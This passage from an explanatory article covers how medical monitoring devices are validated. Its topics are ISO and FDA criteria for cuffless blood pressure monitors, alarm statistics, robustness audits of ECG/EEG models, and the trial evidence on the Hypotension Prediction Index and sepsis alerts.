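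That limit comes from ISO 81060-2, the international standard for testing automatic cuff monitors. The standard requires at least 85 participants, and the testers take three readings from each with the device and four by auscultation. The device must then meet two criteria, one for all the readings and one for each person's average:

- **All readings together:** the mean error must be within 5 mmHg of zero and the SD no more than 8 mmHg.
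- **Averages per person:** the testers average each participant's errors and compute the SD of those averages. The permitted SD depends on the mean error, and falls from about 7 mmHg when the mean error is zero to just under 5 mmHg when it is 5.

Averaging three readings cancels much of the random error, so the per-person criterion is mostly sensitive to errors that the device makes consistently for a given patient. These consistent errors matter a great deal to the patient because taking a second reading helps reduce random error but does not remove them.

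A single participant can decide whether a device passes. *Validation testing of five home blood pressure monitoring devices* reports that one monitor, tested on 85 participants, met the criterion for all readings but missed the per-person criterion for diastolic pressure by less than 0.1 mmHg. The researchers added the next eligible participant, and the monitor passed. The standard allows a group of 86 because 85 is a minimum, but extending a study after a near miss gives the device another chance to pass. Fixing the number of participants in advance would have prevented the extension.

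### Why the ISO criterion is not enough for cuffless devices

Papers on cuffless devices often cite only the standard's limits of 5 and 8 mmHg. According to *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, many of the studies do not meet the standard's other requirements. The review *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring* describes some that had fewer than 85 participants or too few people with abnormal pressures.

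The larger problem is that the standard was written for cuffs on seated, resting people. Many cuffless devices start from a cuff reading, which the FDA calls initialisation, and then estimate how the pressure has changed since. A fake device that stored the cuff reading and displayed it unchanged for a month would look accurate on a calm participant soon after initialisation, because resting pressure varies only moderately. But it could not detect a change in pressure, which is the one task that justifies continuous monitoring.

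*Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit* reports that both its models met the 5 and 8 mmHg limits, but argues that this does not establish accuracy because the limits are meant for cuff readings at rest. The review *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation* re-analyses published results under ISO 81060-2 and concludes that the two limits are insufficient on their own even for readings at rest.

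The FDA keeps both ISO criteria for cuffless devices in its January draft but asks makers to meet them in up to three separate tests, without pooling the data:

| Test | Which devices need it | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | All that report an absolute blood pressure | Compare with the reference soon after set-up |
| Stability | Those that rely on an initial cuff reading or on stored earlier data | Repeat the comparison through the whole period for which the maker claims accuracy, for example on days 14 and 28 of 28 |
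| Change | As for stability, plus those calibrated with personal details such as age | Induce rises and falls of at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic, and compare again |

The fake device would fail the change test, in which at least 30% of measurements should be large rises in pressure and at least 30% large falls. Only participants whose pressure changed enough count towards the result.

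The FDA also recommends 85 participants aged 21 to 50 and typically 85 more for each special population. A maker that wants to include people over 50 and people with irregular heart rhythms should therefore plan for at least 255. At least a quarter of participants should fall into each of three bands of the ten-shade Monk skin tone scale. The agency expects further tests for devices that work while the wearer walks or sleeps, and advises makers to discuss these tests with its staff first.

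In 2014 the engineers' association IEEE issued another protocol, for wearable cuffless devices, but the FDA does not accept its pass marks because it considers them statistically unjustified. According to *Beyond the Cuff*, the European Society of Hypertension's protocol adds measurements after exercise, a change of position and treatment. A claim that a cuffless device "meets the ISO standard" therefore means little unless the maker also states which tests it ran and on whom.

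### Repeatability and reproducibility

A precise device gives nearly the same answer when nothing has changed. The FDA distinguishes repeatability, the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, from reproducibility, the agreement under different conditions specified by the maker, such as another operator or another unit of the device. Both are reported as a standard deviation or as a percentage of the mean. These studies don't require a reference measurement, so they are a cheap way to find faults before an expensive trial.

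When a model is frozen, any variation in its results comes from earlier steps, such as where the nurse places the sensor, how firmly it sits and how cold the finger is. Sensitivity analysis deliberately varies the inputs to find out which matter most.

Repeated measurement is not always possible. The FDA gives the example of a monitor that tracks blood flow and pressure in real time, where the patient's true state has changed by the second reading. A maker can partly solve this by fitting two units to one patient and comparing their simultaneous readings.

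### Detecting events: how many alarms are right

The basic figures for a detector are its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Specificity is the share of event-free time windows in which the monitor gives no alarm, and the false-alarm rate per window is one minus the specificity.

Suppose a monitor with a detection rate of 85% and a specificity of 90% analyses 1,000 time windows, 2% of which contain an event.

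| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17 | 98 | 115 |
| No alarm | 3 | 882 | 885 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 115 alarms are right, about 15%. Clinicians call this share the positive predictive value. If p is the share of windows with an event, D the detection rate and S the specificity, then

share of alarms that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)(1 − S))

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on p. If a maker saves time by building a test set in which half the windows contain an event, 89% of the same model's alarms will be right. The maker should report the figure for the event rate on the ward where nurses will use the device. Raising specificity helps most when events are rare. At 99% specificity, the monitor in the table would give about 10 false alarms, and 63% of its alarms would be right.

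Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the monitor in the table classifies 89.9% of windows correctly, while a device that never sounded an alarm would classify 98% correctly.

Nurses deal with alarms over a whole shift, so makers should convert false alarms per window into false alarms over time. If each window lasts an hour, 98 false alarms in 1,000 windows come to 2.4 per patient per day, or 47 a day on a ward with 20 beds. Detection rates also depend on how events are counted. A slow heartbeat that lasts ten minutes fills 75 windows of eight seconds. A monitor that flags 60 of them has detected the one episode, but its detection rate by window is 80%. Makers should usually report detection by episode and false alarms by hour or day.

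A model normally produces a score, and the maker chooses the threshold above which the alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Papers often report the AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a hospital must use one, and two models with equal AUROCs can differ widely in false alarms at the threshold in use.

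### Predicting events: calibration and lead time

The measures for detection also apply to prediction once the maker has fixed a time horizon. With a 12-hour horizon, for example, an alarm counts as correct if the patient deteriorates within 12 hours. With a longer horizon, more alarms count as correct even if the model is no better, so detection rates are comparable only when the horizons match.

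Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event. The average can be misleading, since a model may give eight hours' warning for some patients and four minutes for others. The detection rate at a minimum lead time is more informative, for instance the share of events with an alarm at least two hours ahead. The time of the event is often uncertain. If nurses record deteriorations an hour after they begin, every lead time in the study is an hour too long. Clinical validation assesses whether staff can do anything useful with the warning.

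Many predictors give a risk in per cent, which should match how often the event occurs. A model is well calibrated if, among the windows to which it assigns a risk of 20%, an event follows in about 20%. (This is unrelated to calibrating a cuffless device against a cuff.) Testers group the predictions by stated risk and plot the share of events in each group against it. If 500 windows carry a risk of 20% but only 50 events follow instead of about 100, the model overstates the risk twofold, even if it ranks patients perfectly and so has an excellent AUROC. Calibration often fails when a model moves to a hospital where the event is rarer.

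For devices that predict outcomes, the FDA mentions calibration analysis, tests of how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients, and survival analysis on data that follow patients over time. Survival analysis accounts for patients who go home before the prediction period ends and whose outcomes are therefore unknown.

### How certain a test result is

A detection rate from a test is an estimate. If a monitor finds 90 of 100 events, its long-run rate could plausibly be lower or higher than 90%. With n events, an observed rate r and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

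(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for 9 of 10, 83% to 94% for 90 of 100, and 88% to 92% for 900 of 1,000.

The FDA describes comparing the limit of the confidence interval with a goal that the maker set beforehand, and it generally does not accept the estimate alone as the main result. The monitor that found 90 of 100 events would not meet a goal of detecting at least 85%, because the lower limit is 83%. Rare events make these studies expensive. If an event occurs in 2% of windows, finding 100 events takes about 5,000 windows.

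The formula assumes that the events are independent, which is false when several come from the same patient. Suppose the 100 events come from 20 patients with five each, and that events in one patient are fairly alike (a correlation of 0.5). They then give only as much information as about 33 independent events, and the interval widens to between 75% and 96%. The FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements makes intervals too narrow, and suggests the bootstrap as one remedy. Statisticians draw many random samples of patients from the study, keeping each patient's data together, and measure how much the result varies.

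Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, used a test set of 15,312 brain-signal recordings from only four people. Resampling recordings instead of people would have made their confidence intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow. It would also have made 27 of 28 pairs of models appear to differ, when only 9 pairs clearly did.

### Results by subgroup

A device can perform well on average but poorly for one group of patients. If a monitor detects 95% of 800 events in younger patients and 70% of 200 events in older ones, its overall detection rate is 90%. The best-known example in monitoring is the pulse oximeter, which tends to read too high on darker skin.

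The FDA recommends analysing results for the same subgroups that it wants to see in the labelling and, where relevant, by the user's skill. It believes that AI devices are particularly prone to unexpected differences, because a model can pick up patterns that hold only in part of the data. Team-NB and IG-NB likewise ask for separate figures, and whether the maker has examined the data on which the model did especially well or badly. Examining those data can reveal a group nobody had thought to define, such as patients with a pacemaker.

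Small subgroups are a weakness of most studies. Ten events are too few to distinguish a detection rate of 65% from one of 95%. The FDA asks for a study large enough to give statistically firm results in a subgroup only if the maker makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks for reasonable numbers. A file can therefore contain a complete table of subgroups in which hardly any row is informative. Reviewers can use the confidence interval beside each figure to judge which rows are reliable. Among 20 subgroups, one may also look bad by chance. Makers should list the subgroups before the test and treat a surprising result as a reason to collect more data.

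### Robustness and distribution shift

A model is robust if its performance holds when sensors, sites, patients or signal quality differ from those in development. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, which means that the joint distribution of inputs x and true values y is different in use than it was in training. New sensors change the inputs, and a ward with healthier patients changes how often events occur. A new drug that slows the heart can change the relation between inputs and true values, so that a heart rate that used to indicate recovery no longer does.

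A test at another hospital mixes all of these changes. If performance drops, the maker doesn't know why, and if it holds, the new hospital may share the quirks of the old one. In September 2026, Mussabayeva and colleagues designed an audit to isolate one possible cause, which is that a model recognises how a signal was recorded and uses this as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

They studied foundation models, large networks that engineers train on many recordings and then reuse for different tasks. The network turns each ECG or EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) into a list of numbers. A small classifier, called a head, turns those numbers into a diagnosis. The audit leaves the network unchanged and proceeds in four steps:

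1. **Recover.** The researchers measure how well a simple classifier can tell from the network's numbers which device or set-up produced the recording.
2. **Stress.** They train an exposed head on data in which device and diagnosis go together, and a control head on the same data, weighted so that the two are unrelated. They then test both heads on the same unseen recordings, once with weights that preserve the link and once with weights that reverse it.
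3. **Intervene.** They find the part of the network's numbers that carries the device information, using training data only, and remove it.
4. **Verify.** They certify this remedy only if it helps more than removing random parts of the same size, and if the loss in ordinary AUROC stays within a margin fixed in advance.

The main result is the excess vulnerability G. If A is the AUROC,

G = (A with link − A reversed) for the exposed head − (A with link − A reversed) for the control head

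Only the weights differ between the two conditions, so a drop that affects the exposed head alone must come from its reliance on the link.

The team first built a shortcut into EEG data on purpose. An EEG measures voltages relative to a reference electrode, and they computed each recording with three different references. In training, they paired one of the references with abnormal results. They then used 8,888 real ECGs from two devices at one site. Of the ECGs from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other.

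| Network and data | G before | G after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, network trained on the diagnosis only | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Remedy certified |
| EEG, network also trained to reconstruct signals | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 | Remedy certified |
| ECGFounder, the two ECG devices | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Remedy certified |
| ECGFounder, two devices with almost no link to diagnosis | 0.00007 | not needed | not needed | No reliance |
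| CLEF-Small, the same ECGs from the two devices | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Remedy refused |

In an experiment with a deliberately built EEG shortcut, switching the reference electrode changed the exposed head's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control head. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because removing the shortcut barely changed the AUROC on either familiar or new references.

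CLEF-Small was refused because removing the device information lowered its AUROC by 0.039, when the researchers had allowed a loss of only 0.01. The removal did cut the model's excess vulnerability by 63%, more than any of 100 random removals did. But the part of the network that held information about the device also held information about the heart, so a maker could not remove one without damaging the other. It would have to retrain the model or collect data in which device and diagnosis are less closely linked.

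How easily the recording device could be identified from a network was a poor guide to how much the network relied on it. The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder than from CLEF-Small, yet CLEF-Small was more than twice as vulnerable. Ease of identification also did not reliably predict performance on data from elsewhere. In one EEG benchmark, the networks that encoded the most information about the recording did worst on new data, while in an ECG benchmark, the network that encoded the least about the site did worst.

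On the ECGs, a head that used only age, sex and year of recording reached a G of 0.061, so "device" there largely reflects which patients were recorded and when, and the audit can't separate this from the hardware. The method also covers only classification, so it has not yet been tried on a blood pressure estimate. It needs recordings of both healthy and sick patients from every device, so a maker whose intensive-care patients all wore one sensor and whose healthy volunteers all wore another cannot run it. That split is also a concern in itself, because a model could tell the two groups apart by the sensor alone.

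The FDA asks makers to assess robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, in proportion to the risk, but it does not prescribe an audit of this kind. For a monitor that hospitals will connect to several brands of sensor, such an audit would be good evidence to add to a multi-site test, but it would not replace that test.

### Stated uncertainty and abstention

Some models report an uncertainty interval with each estimate. A blood pressure monitor might display 118 mmHg with a 90% interval from 108 to 128. Testers count how often the reference falls inside the interval. This share, called coverage, should be close to 90% for a 90% interval. Very wide intervals can reach that coverage but are useless, so testers also report the width. They should check coverage separately in clinically important situations, because it can be 95% at rest and 60% while pressure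 is falling, yet still come out near 90% overall. Intervals tuned on one hospital's data may also be too narrow at another, so testers should measure coverage on data from new sites.

A model can also give no output when the signal is poor. Team-NB and IG-NB ask what the user interface displays when an input is invalid, and whether the user needs an indication of the output's quality. Withholding output can prevent dangerous errors, but it also makes the model look more accurate than it is if testers leave out the discarded cases. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical smartphone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. The one with the stricter quality filter appears more accurate, perhaps only because it rejects the difficult images.

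In patient monitoring, the difficult cases are often the urgent ones. Poor circulation weakens the signal from an optical finger sensor, and circulation often fails as a patient deteriorates. The FDA recommends reporting the share of cases that a quality filter rejects and repeating the analysis as if the model had got all of them wrong. Suppose a filter discards 10 of 100 events and the model catches 81 of the other 90. The maker could advertise a detection rate of 90%, while the worst-case rate is 81%. The worst-case rate better reflects the situation of a nurse who has no reading from a failing patient, unless the monitor sounds an alarm when the signal is missing.

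## Clinical validation: whether the monitor's output helps patients

An accurate monitor does not necessarily help the patient. An alarm that correctly predicted every collapse would score very well in technical validation even if it sounded only thirty seconds beforehand, or only after the nurse had seen the blood pressure falling on the screen. A warning helps only if it arrives early enough to act on, adds to what staff already see, and leads them to a treatment that works. Clinical validation has to establish all three. Effective treatment is the hardest to establish because it depends on medicine and the staff as much as on the model.

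Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to drop, is a good test case. Researchers have studied the timing of its warnings, what they add to the ordinary pressure reading, and their effect on patients.

### An early warning of low blood pressure in surgery

Anaesthetic drugs and blood loss can both lower blood pressure during an operation. Anaesthetists monitor the mean arterial pressure, the average over each heartbeat, and commonly try to keep it above about 65 mmHg. Patients whose pressure falls below this level have more kidney and heart injuries after surgery, although this does not prove that the low pressure causes them.

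The Hypotension Prediction Index is a number from 0 to 100 on the monitor. A higher number means the patient's mean arterial pressure is more likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute within the next 15 minutes. In the original version, a sensor connected to a catheter in the wrist artery records the pressure wave, and software calculates features of its shape. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) report in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* that the developers examined 3,022 individual features and more than 2.6 million combinations, then kept 23 for a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The model is small by machine-learning standards, but outsiders can't examine its parameters because Edwards keeps the formula secret.

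Edwards made a De Novo request in September 2016, and the FDA granted it in March 2018. The agency put the index in class II as the first "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator", a new type of device. It has since cleared further versions, including one in 2023. The FDA's summary of the 2018 decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, describes the evidence. Edwards tested the index on existing recordings from two groups of surgical patients, with the alarm threshold at 85:

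| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 204 |
| Detection rate | 83.7% | 65.8% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Alarms that were right | 886 of 887 | 1,265 of 1,287 |

Edwards also tested the device on five pigs and had 15 clinicians try it in a simulated operating room, to check that they would look at other vital signs before treating a patient. None of this evidence showed that patients spent less time with low blood pressure when their anaesthetist had the index. The FDA judged the benefit probable, reasoning that greater awareness of the risk may help prevent deterioration. According to the label, users should not base treatment on the index alone.

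According to the same summary, when the index read 85 to 89, just above the alarm threshold, the median time to low pressure was 4 minutes, and in one case in ten it was 1.7 minutes or less. At readings of 95 to 99, the median was 1.3 minutes. Four minutes is enough time for an anaesthetist to inject a drug, but leaves little time to find out first why the pressure is falling, as the label recommends.

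### How the choice of test cases inflated the accuracy

A specificity above 99% is surprisingly high for a forecast of something with so many causes. In their editorial, Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London (2022), in *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, called such accuracy "not impossible, but arguably unlikely" in an operating room. Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced it to the way the developers had picked their test cases in the 2018 paper that introduced the index:

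1. The developers found every episode in which the mean pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. They took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier as an "event" sample, whatever the pressure was at that moment.
2. For "non-event" samples, they looked for 30-minute stretches in which the pressure never fell to 75 mmHg or below, at least 20 minutes away from any episode. They took the midpoint of each stretch.
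3. Every non-event sample therefore had a pressure above 75 mmHg, so any sample below 75 had to be an event.
4. On such data, a simple rule that sounds the alarm whenever the pressure is below 75 never gives a false alarm.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that low pressure follows 100 of 1,000 readings, and 60 of those 100 are already below 75 mmHg. Of the other 900 readings, 200 are also below 75, in patients who hover around 70 or dip and recover. An alarm that sounds below 75 mmHg has a detection rate of 60% and a specificity of 78%, and 23% of its alarms are right. If the testers discard those 200 readings, the same alarm has a specificity of 100% and all its alarms are right. The discarded patients are the ones an anaesthetist could use help with, since it is hard to tell who at 70 mmHg will get worse.

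The selection probably affected the model as well as the test, because the developers also applied it to the training data. Below 75 mmHg, the current pressure alone gave a perfect prediction and other features could only make it worse, so training would favour whatever tracked the current pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen present this as speculation because the formula is secret. Their simulation, which used made-up pressures, confirmed that the selection alone markedly raises the AUROC and shifts the ROC curve towards very high specificity.

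They also found the problem in later work. Of eight further validation studies, three had selected their cases in the same way, and three others showed the same bent curve without explaining how they chose cases. Only one compared the index with the current blood pressure. One study that avoided the bias found an AUROC of 0.768, though from only 77 events. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the index is valuable only for what it adds to the pressure reading anaesthetists already have, so testers should compare the two on the same data.

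### The maker's reply

Edwards' side made that comparison two years later. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, re-analysed 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies, with more than four million readings taken 20 seconds apart. Five of the 14 authors were Edwards employees by the time of publication, and the company paid the journal's publication fee. The team repeated the original "backward" analysis, which starts from the events and looks back. It then ran a "forward" one, which takes every usable reading outside an episode of low pressure and checks whether an episode follows. The forward analysis is closer to what happens in an operating room and leaves out no awkward middle range. For patients with arterial lines, the AUROCs were:

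| Warning time | Index, backward | Index, forward | Current pressure alone, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

The index did well without the biased selection, and Davies and colleagues correctly conclude that it predicts low pressure accurately whichever method is used. The last column matters more to a hospital because it shows that the ordinary pressure reading did as well as the index at all three warning times, with only small differences that are within the margin of error.

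Davies and colleagues still defend the index, noting that none of its 23 features is the mean pressure itself and that at 75 mmHg the index can take any value from 7 to 98. So the index is not a mere copy of the pressure, although the current pressure accounts for 77% of its variation.

They also argue that the pressure's good score is statistically trivial. Pressure falls gradually, so a patient passes through 70 on the way to 65, and heart rate predicts its own future values just as well. This is a fair reason not to be impressed by an AUROC of 0.93, but it applies equally to the index.

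The most practical objection to an alarm based on blood pressure alone is that it would lead to overtreatment. The best cut-off would be 72 mmHg, but only 18% of readings of 72 were followed by low pressure within 15 minutes, so treating every one would mean treating most patients needlessly. However, 72 is the highest reading that would set off the alarm, and the risk is presumably higher at lower readings such as 68. In the 5-minute forward comparison, the index had a detection rate of 87% and a specificity of 84%, against 86% and 86% for pressure, so the two will produce similar numbers of false alarms.

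Some evidence favours the index. Davies and colleagues counted how many predictions improved when they used the index instead of pressure, and found a net gain of 7.6% if missed events and false alarms matter equally. The gain rises to 45% if avoiding a false alarm counts ten times as much. Whether the index adds anything useful therefore depends partly on how much weight false alarms are given. *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective*, an observational study of 100 surgical patients, found that the index had no advantage over plain pressure thresholds.

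### Trials that measured low blood pressure

An alarm that is no more accurate than the pressure display could still help if it prompts anaesthetists to act sooner. Randomised trials can test this by comparing care guided by the index with usual care. Most measure the time-weighted average of low pressure, which is how far and for how long pressure falls below 65 mmHg, averaged over the operation. For example, ten minutes at 60 mmHg in a 200-minute operation gives 5 × 10 / 200 = 0.25 mmHg.

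The two best-known early trials, both from 2020, had different results. Wijnberge and colleagues compared the index with standard care in elective non-cardiac surgery and found less low blood pressure with the index, though a follow-up study of the same trial found no difference after the operation. Maheshwari and colleagues ran a larger pilot trial, with 214 patients, and found no difference during surgery. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports that Maheshwari's team thought anaesthetists had often not followed the alerts, because the warning was short, the treatment scheme was complicated, or they ignored it. The short warning times in the FDA's summary make this explanation plausible.

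Most later trials found a benefit. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021) found less low blood pressure but more high blood pressure, and anaesthetists gave more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found almost no low blood pressure in the index group. *Year in Review 2025* describes Habicher and colleagues' trial in lung surgery, and *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* (2026) reports one in planned caesarean sections.

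| Trial | Patients | Low pressure, index against control | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cardiac surgery, 2020 (Maheshwari) | 214 | No difference | |
| Moderate- and high-risk surgery, 2021 | 99 | 0.16 against 0.50 mmHg | More high pressure with the index |
| General anaesthesia, 2024 | 60 | 0.02 against 0.37 mmHg | |
| Lung surgery (Habicher) | 150 | Fewer and shorter episodes | Kidney injury 6.7% against 4.2%, not significant |
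| Caesarean section, 2026 | 96 | 0.24 against 1.67 mmHg | Less nausea and vomiting |

Pooled results also favor the index. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* found that patients in the index groups spent about 16 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg. But results varied between trials far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect. In another pooled analysis, *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, a statistical test suggested publication bias, meaning that small trials with disappointing results may not have been published.

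The trials also can't separate the effect of the index from the effect of the extra attention that comes with it. Anaesthetists can't be blinded to an alarm, and in most of these trials the index group also followed a treatment scheme that the control group did not have. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that an ordinary alarm set at 75 mmHg might work as well. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a head and neck surgery trial, partly addressed this by using three groups, one of which followed the same treatment scheme without the index. It found less hypotension with the index, although staff followed the protocol only about 71% of the time. A trial with a plain pressure alarm in the control group would be a more direct test.

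The weakest design has no randomised control group. In *Acumen hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, 406 patients treated with the index spent an average of 9 minutes below 65 mmHg, compared with 25 minutes for patients in older hospital records. The index may explain part of the difference, but anaesthetists in the study, unlike those in the older records, knew that this time was being measured, which may have made them more attentive to low blood pressure.

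### Whether patients recovered better

Low blood pressure in an unconscious patient, such as a mean arterial pressure of 63 mmHg, matters because it may harm the kidneys, heart and brain. It is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcomes patients care about. A surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves those outcomes.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of the index, which assessed kidney function. The trial randomised 958 older or sicker patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analysed 917. Anaesthetists in the index group were to consider fluids or drugs when the index rose above 80, while those in the other group followed their usual practice without the index. Edwards supplied no products and had no part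 in running the trial or analysing the data. The staff who assessed kidney function did not know which group a patient had been in.

| Outcome | Index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 6 days |
| Received drugs to support blood pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |

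Only the difference in drugs was statistically significant. The index changed what anaesthetists did, without any visible benefit to patients. It could still help, since the 95% confidence interval for the risk of kidney injury runs from 46% lower to 49% higher. The team designed the trial to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, but only 7% of the control group had a kidney injury. To detect a halving from 7%, they would have needed about 1,270 patients.

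The team did not measure low blood pressure during the operations or record how closely staff followed the protocol, so we can't tell at which step the benefit was lost. The alarms may not have reduced low pressure in these hospitals, which already had experience with the index and where the control group often had advanced monitors too. Or the alarms may have reduced low pressure without benefiting the kidneys.

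Even a monitor that predicts low blood pressure perfectly may not help patients, because it is unclear whether preventing low pressure improves their outcomes. In Habicher's trial, low pressure fell but kidney injury did not, though with only eight cases of kidney injury in total, the trial had little chance of detecting a difference. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises trials for intensive-care doctors, notes that researchers still do not know whether low pressure during surgery causes organ damage or is just more common in sicker patients. Trials of blood pressure targets have had mixed results. INPRESS found less organ dysfunction, while two others found no effect on major cardiovascular events.

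The caesarean trial is the exception, because mothers are awake and notice nausea. But it was small, and its control group had conventional non-invasive monitoring, so some of the benefit may have come from measuring the pressure continuously. Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025) pooled abdominal surgery trials in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*. They found less low pressure with the index, but considered the clinical relevance of the reduction uncertain because of the lack of blinding and the high risk of bias. Their conclusion is a reasonable summary of the evidence on the index so far.

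### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems a better target for prediction because early antibiotics can save lives. But hospitals became cautious after a 2021 study in which outside researchers tested a sepsis model built into the Epic health record system. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that more than half of US hospitals had deployed the model. In the test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

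In a group of 100 patients, seven of whom had sepsis, the model would have raised 18 alerts and caught about two of the seven cases, so roughly seven in eight alerts would have been false. Doctors who get used to so many false alerts may stop looking at them, including the correct ones. These figures describe one model at one time and are weak evidence about newer ones. The case still matters because thousands of doctors received the warnings before an independent test showed how often they were wrong.

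The 2021 test showed that the model was too inaccurate to help most patients with sepsis, but good accuracy would not have shown that patients benefit. A sepsis alarm that fires after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics doesn't help, even if it is accurate, and one that leads staff to give antibiotics to many patients without an infection does some harm. To find out whether patients benefit, a hospital group could switch the alarm on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths and antibiotic use with the other wards. Randomising wards works better than randomising patients, because a nurse who has learned from the alarm what to look for will also treat the patients without it differently. The control wards would also provide the unaffected comparison that the notified bodies suggest for alarms that change the events they predict.

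### How many authorised devices have outcome evidence

Few AI devices have had as many trials as the Hypotension Prediction Index. In a review published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues started from 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical database PubMed for device names together with outcomes such as death or readmission. They also collected links to registered trials from the FDA's public device summaries and looked for publications from those trials.

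The researchers found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had posted results, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Three trials, 0.2% of the number of devices, had a patient-centred main outcome, defined as survival, serious illness, hospital admission, quality of life, daily functioning or symptoms. Most of the others measured accuracy. Most trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index would not meet the patient-centred definition, because they measured minutes of low blood pressure.

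The figure of three is probably too low. Many links came from summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device, so trials that start later, like the 917-patient kidney trial, are easy to miss. The search also left out unregistered studies and makers' internal files, and the team could not access some summaries in full. The count of 34 is slightly too high, because the team's breakdown lists four of those trials as retrospective.

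Of the 1,357 devices in the review, 78% are for radiology, and much of that software measures or sorts images. Among the 126 cardiovascular devices, 9.5% had a registered trial, while none of the 22 anaesthesiology devices did. The review did not sort devices by risk class or compare them with devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices have less evidence than non-AI devices of similar risk.

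A second review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, used a different method and also found few randomised trials. It covered 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Study details were available for 368, and only six of the studies were randomised trials. Even if both reviews missed several times as many trials as they found, outcome evidence would still be rare.

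### Whether low-risk devices need outcome trials

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require makers to register a prospective trial for every class II and class III AI device before clearance. They propose that makers first test the device on existing data, then run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and afterwards run a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes that matter to patients. They also suggest that insurers pay according to proven benefit, because makers now gain little from a trial that might fail.

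The case against requiring trials of patient benefit for every device is strongest when the device measures something doctors already use. If a new heart-rate algorithm agrees with an ECG, no trial is needed to show that knowing the heart rate is useful. Most class II devices are cleared on this logic, since a device that does the same job as its predicate should help patients as much. Trials also take years, and the maker may have replaced the software by the time the results arrive.

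In its 2018 decision on the Hypotension Prediction Index, the FDA reasoned that a software fault would probably cause only minor injury, because the anaesthetist can see the patient's other vital signs. It used that judgement to decide how much software documentation the manufacturer, Edwards, had to supply. The agency weighed the device's benefits and risks separately, and for that it accepted laboratory, animal and retrospective patient data.

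The argument from low risk is weaker for predictive alarms. The index is low-risk to the extent that anaesthetists don't act on it alone, but it can help patients only if they act on it. In the kidney trial, patients in the index group got more pressure-raising drugs, and the FDA had named unnecessary fluid or drugs after a false alarm as the main risk. A maker that claims benefits because its alarm changes treatment can't fairly dismiss the risks by calling the alarm background information.

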